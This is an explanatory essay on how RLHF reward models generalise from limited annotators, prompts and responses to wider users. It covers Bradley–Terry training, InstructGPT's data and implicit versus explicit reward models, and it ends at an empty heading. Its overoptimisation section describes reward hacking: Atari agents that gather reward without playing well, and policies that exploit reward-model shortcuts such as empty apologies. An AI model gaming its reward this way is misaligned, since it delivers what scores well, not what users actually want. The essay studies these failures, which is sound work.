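# How reward models generalise from sampled annotators and chosen prompts to a wider population of users

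## How a reward model is trained from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. To train one, developers have people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, then train the model to predict those picks. Developers use the scores to steer language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, towards text that people like better. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is useful because most people can say which of two responses they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary.

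The people who make these choices are called annotators (many papers say labelers), and each choice is called a comparison. Users, the people the finished system serves, are a different and far larger group. A reward model learns from a limited set of annotators, prompts and responses, then scores new responses to new prompts on behalf of users who were not consulted. How accurate its scores are in these new cases depends a good deal on where the training data came from.

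### The steps of RLHF

Two OpenAI projects established the method for language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to a wide range of requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

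Developers choose prompts, and a language model generates several responses to each one. This model has usually already been trained on examples of good answers. Annotators say which responses they prefer, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. In both projects the reward model was itself a language model, with its final layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, replaced by one that outputs a single number. The reward model therefore started with a knowledge of language that the comparisons alone could not have taught it.

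There are two common ways to use a finished reward model. The simpler is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with n as high as 512.

The other way is to train the language model, which in this role takes the name policy. The policy writes a response, receives the reward model's score, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person reads these responses as training runs. Both projects therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

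R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The policy gives the response probability π, and the original model gives it probability π₀. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards text unlike the reward model's training data.

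Best-of-n sampling also moves away from the starting policy, by log n − (n − 1)/n on the same measure. This is 1.2 for n = 8 and only 5.2 for n = 512, whereas the final summarisation policies had moved 14 and 18. Reinforcement learning can therefore take a policy much further from the responses that annotators saw. Developers can partly correct for this by having annotators compare the new policy's responses and retraining the reward model, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved responses from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

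### From choices to scores

An annotator's choice is a fact about two responses, while a reward model must give a number to one. The Bradley–Terry model makes the connection. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the prompt is a request for a story about a bear at the beach, and the reward model scores story A at 2 and story B at 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%.

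Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the annotator picked story A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the two stories' scores. If the annotator picked B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly. When 73 annotators in 100 pick A and 27 pick B, these effects cancel and the gap settles at 1.

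The size of the gap between the rewards for A and B reflects how the annotators' choices divided, and different groups of people can produce the same division. Every annotator might lean mildly towards A and pick it about 73% of the time, or 73 annotators might firmly prefer A while 27 firmly prefer B. A pooled reward model, which learns from everyone's comparisons without knowing who made each one, ends up with a gap of about 1 in both cases.

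Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt has a guaranteed meaning, as Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. Scores of 102 and 101 for the two bear stories would fit the comparisons as well as 2 and 1, because the loss subtracts one score from the other, which cancels any amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of 2 for a bear story and 1.5 for some tax advice is therefore no reason to think the story is the better response. Developers set the zero point by convention. Both OpenAI projects shifted the scores so that human-written reference answers averaged zero.

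In practice the scores are less arbitrary than the theory allows. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tried to predict, from the prompt alone, the average reward that a given language model would earn on it. For one reward model and five language models, a simple linear predictor explained between 46% and 59% of the variation across prompts. They speculate that training on many prompts with only a few responses each nudges the reward model towards a single scale, which the loss itself does not enforce.

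### Who and what stood behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues describe their data in unusual detail, which makes InstructGPT a good case for seeing how thin the human evidence can be. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test with four parts:

- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on);
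- how often the candidate's rankings of responses agreed with the researchers' rankings;
- how well the candidate answered a small set of delicate prompts, as graded by the researchers;
- which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

The test had soft cut-offs of roughly 75% agreement on the first two parts and 6 out of 7 on the third. It was meant to find people alert to the concerns of different groups, but half of it measured agreement with OpenAI's staff. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. While collecting the training data, they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed this order for the final evaluations. With different instructions, the same 40 people could have produced different comparisons.

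Nineteen of the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT answered a voluntary survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" acknowledges that the contractors do not represent the people who would use the system. In a preliminary check, though, annotators who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

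The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts. Contractors wrote 6,623 of them, many to get the project started, since customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. The other 26,584 came from customers trying early InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. The team removed near-duplicates, capped the number of prompts from any one user at 200, and excluded prompts from customers' finished products. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. More than 96% of the text was English. About 46% of the customer prompts asked the model to write something and 11% asked it to brainstorm. Public datasets of the time had a different mixture of tasks, and models trained on them did worse on the customers'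 prompts.

To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses at once. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the whole set comes to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But the pairs from one ranking all reflect one person's reading of one prompt, and they overlap so heavily that the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data at the expense of new cases) when the team shuffled them together as if they were separate. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt as a single unit. Because of cost, most comparisons had only one contractor's judgement, and that contractor had to guess from the text of the prompt what the customer who wrote it had wanted.

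OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* put ChatGPT's audience in 2026 at more than 1 billion people a week. InstructGPT's forty contractors would be about one for every 25 million of them, though the ratio is only illustrative because ChatGPT does not run on the 2022 reward model. A small sample can still be a good one. Opinion pollsters can survey a thousand people to represent a whole country because they try to draw them at random. InstructGPT's contractors came through two hiring channels and were selected using a test of agreement with the researchers.

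### Accuracy and its ceiling

Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the response the person chose above the other. Guessing gets 50%. People disagree with one another about which response is better, so an accuracy of 70% does not mean the model has missed 30% of what there was to learn.

In the summarisation project, annotators evaluating the main models agreed with each other 73% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other at the same rate. InstructGPT's contractors, who worked on a far wider range of tasks, agreed 72.6% of the time. If two careful people choose differently on more than a quarter of pairs, no model that sees only the text can match every choice.

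A reward model's best possible accuracy can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair, 84 in 100 annotators would choose the same response. Two random annotators then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always picks the majority's choice is right 84% of the time. Now suppose that annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. They again agree 73% of the time, but no model can be right more than 73% of the time. These are the two extremes, so the best possible accuracy at this agreement rate is between 73% and 84%. A model at 70% has made roughly three fifths to nine tenths of the possible improvement over guessing, which is right 50% of the time.

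Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence that majorities are more reliable than individuals. On a subset of the data, taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement ranged from about 65% when the less proficient annotators judged the hardest comparisons to about 85% when the most proficient judged the easiest, so an accuracy figure means little without the agreement rate on the same test. When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement reached about 95%, which suggests that some of the disagreement about summaries came from oversight rather than taste. I would not expect this to hold for questions about politics or religion.

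A reward model's accuracy improves slowly with more data. In the summarisation work, doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single human.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the same sequence of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy as the template still in use. The range of reward models and the source of the labels have changed, however. Early reward models scored one kind of task, such as summaries. Many now score responses across chat, mathematics and code, and others score images and video. Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, skip the separate reward model and adjust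 the policy directly on the comparisons, but they still need someone to make those comparisons.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) divides current reward models into discriminative ones, which output only a score, and generative ones, which produce their judgement as text. In *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a generative model receives a prompt, two responses and an instruction to answer "A" or "B", and its probability of writing "A" is used as its preference for response A. To score a single response, the system compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the results, since language models tend to favour one position. Some generative models also write out their reasoning before giving an answer. The training loss in *GRAM* is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry loss plus a term that restrains overconfidence.

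In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares responses using a list of written principles, which costs much less than paying annotators. People still choose the principles, and many reward models are also trained on human comparisons. *GRAM*, for example, uses them in its second stage, after a first stage that needs no preference labels.

Another cheap source of training data is users' own behaviour. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes learning rewards from the traces that people leave as they use a system. These traces don't fully close the gap between annotators and users, because they have two defects. First, they contain no definite negatives, since a user who gives no sign of approval has not necessarily rejected the response. Second, they suffer from selection bias, because the responses that users react to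 are not a random sample of the responses they read.

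## The three kinds of generalisation and the population they refer to

Every comparison involves a person, a prompt, two responses and a choice. Once a reward model is in use, the person, the prompt and the responses can all be new to it, so there are three kinds of generalisation to keep apart. Some notation helps. Let u be the person, x the prompt, y and y′ the two responses, and z the choice (1 if the person picks y, 0 if the person picks y′). The probability of any combination is a product of four factors:

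P(u, x, y, y′, z) = P(u) · P(x | u) · P(y, y′ | u, x) · P(z | u, x, y, y′)

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes data collection as a sequence of four steps. A developer draws a person from some population, draws prompts for that person, and draws two responses to each prompt. The person then chooses between the two responses.

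The last factor is a probability because people don't always repeat their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and they favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all their choices were equally firm, each person would pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and even a perfect model of that person would mispredict about a fifth of their choices. The sample is small, but it shows that a single mismatch between a score and a choice proves little.

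The first three factors correspond to the three kinds of generalisation, each of which can fail through sampling error or distribution shift. Sampling error comes from a finite sample and shrinks as developers collect more data from the same source. Distribution shift is a difference between that source and the conditions of use, so more data from that source does not remove it.

| New to the reward model | Sampling error | Distribution shift |
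|---|---|---|
| Responses | The same language model writes further responses | A different language model, or a policy that training has changed, writes them |
| Prompts | People ask more questions of the usual sort | People bring tasks that the training prompts left out |
| Users | Further people arrive through the same recruitment channel | People arrive whom that channel would not have reached |

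More data helps only with the factor it adds to. If forty annotators make twice as many comparisons, the developer has more prompts and responses but still only forty people. The error bound that Barreto and colleagues derive stops shrinking at some point, however many comparisons each person makes. Hiring 4,000 people through the same freelancing site would give a much better picture of that site's users, but not of anyone else.

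Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the rule linking inputs to choices stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the idea to responses. It defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the responses of a policy optimised against it.

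In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) come close to changing one factor at a time. They trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons between responses from 17 language models, then built four tests by combining either familiar or new prompts with responses from either the same 17 models or four new ones. The new prompts came from the same dataset as the old ones, so they mostly test for sampling error, whereas the four new models introduce a distribution shift. Another reward model made all the choices in place of people, so the tests don't cover generalisation to new users.

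The usual measure of success also does not account for who the annotators are. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) follows several earlier papers in measuring generalisation by accuracy on unseen preferences, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Since these records do not identify who made the choice, we cannot use the accuracy to determine whether the model works for new people.

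### Predicting the annotators and predicting everyone else

Barreto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation by whose choices the reward model predicts. Intra-user generalisation means predicting the choices of the people who supplied the training data, on prompts and responses they have not yet judged. Inter-user generalisation means predicting the choices of anyone in the population. If ℓ is the loss on one prediction for a user u, and Û is the set of annotators, the goal is a low E[ℓ | u ∈ Û] for intra-user generalisation and a low E[ℓ], averaged over all users, for inter-user generalisation.

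On their account a pooled reward model achieves neither, because it makes the same prediction for every user. It estimates an average,

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = E over u of P(y preferred to y′ | x, u),

which amounts to modelling one imaginary person who holds the population's average preferences. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can give everyone the first answer and always disappoint the 49%, or it can alternate and disappoint everybody about half the time.

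The benefit of knowing the user depends on how preferences vary across the population. In the earlier bear-story example, each person might choose story A 73% of the time, or 73% of people might always choose it and the rest never. Showing everyone story A matches 73% of choices in both cases. A system that knew each user's preference would match every choice in the divided population, but still only 73% where everyone has the same mild preference. "Neither" is also a slightly harsh verdict on pooled models, because an average predicts a stranger's choice well where people agree.

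Barreto and colleagues define inter-user generalisation for annotators and users drawn from the same population. Their definition therefore covers the error from sampling people but not distribution shift, and they note that the average above is a good target only if that population represents the intended users. What counts as a new user is also ambiguous. *LoRe* (2025) reports "seen accuracy" for known users and "unseen accuracy" for new ones, but it gives the system a few labelled comparisons from each new user before testing it. This is much easier than serving someone who has provided no comparisons.

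### Why a reward model is not an election

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting and other ways of combining many people's preferences into one result. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares standard elections with RLHF. In a standard election, the voters and candidates are fixed, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks every candidate. In RLHF, the "candidates" are all possible pairs of a prompt and a response. Each annotator sees a tiny fraction of these pairs, few annotators see any one pair, and the annotators may not represent the public. An election needs to produce a winner, but a reward model must be able to score any pair, including those that did not exist when the annotators gave their preferences.

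Dai and Fleisig divide the task into two problems, extending known preferences to new outputs and combining the preferences of people who disagree. They think RLHF research has focused almost entirely on extending preferences, which is reasonable only if annotators don't really disagree. A developer who could ask everyone about every output would not need to extend preferences, but would still have to choose a rule for combining them.

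They also restate some classic requirements on voting rules to cover people and responses outside the data. Unanimity becomes the condition that if every person in the population prefers one alternative to another by more than some margin, the scores must also differ by more than that margin. Election officials can check unanimity by reading the ballots, but a reward model's developers can't because most of the relevant preferences were never collected.

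In elections, Condorcet consistency requires that a candidate whom majorities prefer to each rival wins. Their version compares the average strength of preference across the population, which can differ from the majority preference they intend it to capture. If 60 of 100 people prefer A by 1 unit and the other 40 prefer B by 2, B is ahead on average (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2) although most people prefer A.

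Annotators' comparisons only determine the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Hong and colleagues' description therefore fits the data better than Dai and Fleisig's, which treats every prompt-response pair as a candidate in a single contest. In Hong and colleagues' description, there is in effect a separate Bradley–Terry model for each prompt, and the reward model replaces all of them with one shared set of parameters. Sharing parameters lets the reward model score responses to a prompt that no annotator has seen.

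### Cases that blur the categories

A simple way to test a reward model is to set aside a random tenth of the comparisons, but a model could score well on this test without generalising in any of the three senses. Suppose 100 annotators make 200 comparisons each. Each annotator then has about 180 comparisons in the training set and 20 in the test set, so the test includes no new people. The same language models also wrote the responses in both sets. If annotators ranked several responses at once, as InstructGPT's contractors did, the prompts overlap too. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, of which about 32 land in the training set and 4 in the test set. If the training pairs place A above B and B above C, they already imply the answer to a test comparison of A and C.

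Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured how much random splits can overstate a model's accuracy, using language-understanding datasets that predate modern chatbots. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 annotators, accuracy on questions from annotators absent from the training data was between 12 and 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size. In a related test, adding a small share of a new annotator's questions to the training data raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, so difficulty alone does not explain the drop. On MNLI, which had 380 annotators and about 400,000 examples, the differences went in both directions and stayed within 5 points.

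Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and testing. But the effect they found may differ in size for reward models. Their annotators wrote the text and left traces of their style in it, whereas preference annotators usually choose between machine-written texts.

Even the term "unseen response" is ambiguous, because a prompt and a response can both appear in the training data but never together. An example is good tax advice given in reply to a request for a bear story. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) describes how a reward model can fail on such pairs when its scores depend too much on the response and too little on the prompt. It is therefore safer to apply "unseen" to the prompt and response as a pair, as Dai and Fleisig do.

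When the users change, the prompts tend to change too. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries write their own prompts and rate responses from 21 language models. They grouped 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and found some significant links between people's identity and their choice of topic, although people of varied backgrounds wrote about every topic. Participants' ratings also affected which responses they saw, because the model they rated highest in the opening turn supplied all the later responses in that conversation. A change in P(u) can therefore also change P(x | u) and P(y, y′ | u, x).

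These links affect what a pooled model learns. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X* that people's prompts are loosely related to their preferences, so a model trained on everyone's data can pick up some differences between users without knowing who they are. Suppose half of all annotators are programmers, who pick the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, while everyone else picks it 20% of the time. On prompts that both groups are equally likely to write, annotators pick the shorter answer 55% of the time on average. On coding prompts, four in five of which come from programmers, the average is 76%, and the model learns that coding answers should be short. If beginners later take up coding until they write half of these prompts, the correct average falls to 55%, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the prompts read the same.

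A prompt can also state the user's preference. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for testing reward models on diverse preferences, has 1,097 test cases, each with four responses in different styles. Each response comes with three differently worded prompts that call for its style. Once the prompt states what the user wants, everyone can agree on the best response. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reward model can follow a stated preference, which is a different problem from handling users who leave their preferences unstated.

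To isolate the effect of new users, a researcher could have new people judge the same prompts and responses that the original annotators judged. But they would then be judging responses to somebody else's prompts, so the notation needs another variable for the prompt's author, who knows why they asked the question. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that users are better placed to judge answers to their own questions because they know the subject much better. It also proposes ways to filter out careless choices, since a company can monitor hired annotators more closely than casual users.

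It is hard to say how much is lost when a stranger judges on a user's behalf. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' labels for posts with the writers' own. The typical annotator from a demographic group similar to the writer's identified 60% of the emotions that writers reported, compared with 56% for other annotators. That gap is small, and it concerns broad categories of emotion rather than preferences between responses. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) explicitly asked its six annotators to judge for someone else. They read a description of an imaginary user and judged which response to a coding prompt would serve that user better. A reward model trained on such answers would predict what annotators think another person prefers.

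### Whose judgement counts as correct

All these tests treat somebody's choice as the right answer, which is not always justified when people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets by hand. Some concerned formatting, refusals or personal taste, while others arose because some annotators missed an error or took it less seriously than others did. Researchers once treated such disagreement as noise to remove, but according to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), they increasingly model it as information about how people's perspectives differ. Neither treatment suits every case, because annotators can be asked to do quite different things.

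Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs that annotators can have: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority over how the system behaves. Suppose a reward model scores a tactful answer above a blunt one, but a user outside the sample prefers the blunt one. Whether the model has made an error depends on which job the annotators had.

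If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the user's preference doesn't matter. Annotators are there to make the choices the designers would make if they had time, and the model is wrong only if the designers would have picked the blunt answer. Coyne places InstructGPT here because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. By this standard, forty contractors were not too few, and screening them for agreement with OpenAI's staff made sense. The best argument for extension is that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product responds, and if it makes the judgements itself, everyone knows who is responsible for the results. But this also lets a handful of unelected people decide how a system responds to everyone else, which Coyne warns risks elitism and paternalism.

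Annotators' judgements can be evidence about a question of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. In that case, a user's disagreement shows an error only if the user is right. There is a strong case for consulting annotators on such questions, because designers have no special knowledge of medicine and the majority view of many independent judges is reliable when each is right more often than not. Annotators' expertise matters more here than how well they represent users, and developers can reasonably treat disagreement as noise.

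If the evidence is about a community's standards, such as whether a phrase is offensive, disagreement within the community is part of what the model is meant to capture. A prediction that 73% of people will prefer the tactful answer is wrong if the true share is 40%, but one user who prefers the blunt answer does not refute it. Surveying a representative sample is the natural way to find the true share, and designers who relied on their own impressions would probably get it wrong.

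This reasoning assumes that people hold stable views to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tests the assumption by measuring how much an annotator's ratings vary across prompts about the same kind of harm, then comparing that with the variation across random sets of the same annotator's ratings. If the two are about equal, the annotator may have no settled view of that harm or may have formed one on the spot, or the measurement may be flawed. The measure cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the annotator had no settled view, a different answer from an unsampled user does not reveal a mistake.

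Authority depends on who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree. This approach suits questions on which reasonable people persistently differ and no independent standard settles the answer, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. The democratic argument for it is that people who can speak for the public should make the decisions that affect the public.

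Under a majority rule, the user who prefers the blunt answer has been outvoted, and the model has made no error. If the annotators were not a random or representative sample, the user does have a complaint, because those annotators had no authority to decide, even if a proper sample would have reached the same result. Coyne adds that designers must also agree to be bound by the decision, which they seldom do explicitly.

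These roles can conflict. If designers remove annotators who disagree with them, the remaining annotators lose the independence their authority depends on. Instructions can also leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's contractors had to judge whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a contractor could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or personal opinion. If contractors interpret it differently, P(z | u, x, y, y′) mixes answers to several questions, and we cannot tell from any sample of users which question the model has learned to answer.

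Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate tasks and choosing the annotators' role in each. The right test of generalisation then depends on the task. For offensiveness, developers should compare the predicted split of opinion with the choices of new people from the target population. For medication doses, they need experts. For the tone of a company's chatbot, the designers can check new responses themselves.

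## Responses unlike those the annotators compared

A reward model used in RLHF will have to score unfamiliar responses even if the system's users and their questions never change. Training the policy makes high-scoring kinds of response more common, including kinds that were rare or absent in the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that accurate predictions on the original responses do not guarantee good behaviour on the trained policy's responses.

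A milder shift happens when a different language model writes the responses, for instance because a developer reuses an old reward model with a new chatbot. Those responses may differ in style or language, but nobody has selected them for their scores, so the reward model will overrate some and underrate others. Training a policy on the scores makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer, so the errors no longer cancel out.

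### Responses from a different source

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate the effect of unfamiliar responses from that of unfamiliar prompts. They tested a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project on data from OpenAI's summarisation work, in which the prompt is a Reddit post and the response is a summary. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

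| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the posts lowered the model's accuracy by 2 points, while translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. The last column shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it gives its choices an 80% probability. When the summaries were in another language, the model became less accurate but not correspondingly less confident.

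In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, at increasing rates. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed many, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on the original text. Translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words. The reward model's overconfidence on slightly altered summaries is awkward for RLHF, because a policy that drifts gradually will first produce responses just outside the training data. Changing words in the posts had much less effect. Even completely random posts reduced accuracy less than expected, which suggests that the model scored the summaries largely without reference to the posts.

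LeVine and colleagues also tried a warning signal that uses only the two scores and treats low ones as a sign of unfamiliar text. Given one example with translated summaries and one without, the signal would identify the translated one 73% of the time. It would be of little use against a policy trained on the reward model, because that policy's responses score highly whether or not they are good.

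These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one small model and one task, and machine translation is an odd substitute for another chatbot's responses. A bad translation can also spoil the better of two summaries, so that the annotator's original choice is no longer right.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

How well a reward model copes with new responses also depends on how it computes its score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains no separate reward model, but the policy it produces can still serve as one. Its implicit reward for a response is

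r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the model it started from. A response scores highly if training has made it more likely. An ordinary reward model, with an output layer that produces a score, is called explicit. The difference matters in practice because some developers run DPO in rounds, using a reward model to choose between the policy's new responses, and the implicit one is free.

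Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training datasets. They tested each reward model on held-out data from its own training set and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments on held-out data, but in over 90% of those on the other datasets. There, the implicit models were less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

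Since those datasets differ in both prompts and responses, Lin and colleagues also varied one at a time. To change the responses, they kept the prompts from a chat dataset, had two versions of Llama-3-8B answer them, and used GPT-4 to choose between the answers. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit model did better both times. They then ran two further rounds of DPO on a small model whose length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was initially 10.1%. The win rate rose to 13.9% when they used the explicit reward model to choose between the new responses, and to 11.1% when they used the implicit one.

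*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* attributes the difference to the implicit model's reliance on the exact tokens (words and word fragments) in a response. An explicit model scores the language model's internal representation of the response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training that raises the score of "Yes, I agree" is likely to raise the score of "Absolutely" too. An implicit model scores the probability of the exact tokens. "Yes" and "Absolutely" are alternative first words of a response, so making one more likely can make the other less likely.

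In a simplified setting, with fixed representations and one-token responses, the paper proves that an implicit model never exceeds 50% accuracy on tokens absent from its training data. An explicit model can rank them correctly if their representations are well organised. In an experiment, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both kinds scored 100% on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored 2%, far worse than guessing, because training had shifted their scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

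The same paper reports results on realistic data, averaged over six language models:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

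Implicit models handled new wording badly, but after training on chat they were about 10 points better than explicit models at judging maths and code, a reversal the paper doesn't explain. The gap on held-out chat conflicts with the near tie Lin and colleagues found, so its size probably depends on the models and training settings. Explicit models are not very robust either, since they lost almost 9 points when the responses were paraphrased or translated.

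One popular explanation had been that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. To test this, the researchers trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models could not produce any, but they recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit models.

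### When a higher score means a worse response

Overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where people's real preference stops rising. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early example in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents to play nine games without access to the game score. A reward model learned from comparisons between clips of play, each under two seconds long, while the agent trained alongside it and supplied new clips. When they froze the reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch, the reward model's score kept climbing while the actual game score collapsed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also reports this result.

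*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes agents that collected reward without playing well. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. The reward model rewarded getting close to success, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding and seldom jumped up to catch him.

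Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimisation with human judges. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked annotators to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries, but with more training people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The later reward models did better on summaries from policies trained on human feedback, agreeing with annotators 62% of the time. Both summaries in each of these pairs came from improved policies, which probably made the choice harder.

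*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. Reward models often learn unintended shortcuts like this, including giving high scores to long answers.

A mistake like this can do great damage while barely lowering a reward model's accuracy, because accuracy is an average over the responses that were common before selection, whereas selection depends on the highest scores. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a policy's responses is an empty apology, which the reward model scores above everything else, and that the model ranks all other pairs correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain an apology, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. But when the model picks the best of 10 responses, it picks an apology 1% of the time, because that is how often the 10 include one. With 1,000 responses it does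 so 63% of the time, and with 5,000 more than 99% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can magnify errors in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows that, in the ideal policy for a given reward model and a KL penalty of strength β, an error of Δr in the reward gap between two responses multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δr/β). Suppose the apology scores 1 point above all the other responses, which score the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people should prefer it to any one of the others only 73% of the time. But with β = 0.1, its odds increase by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which would take it from 0.1% of the policy's responses to 96%. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, depending on the algorithm and the policy's capacity.

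### Measuring the rise and fall

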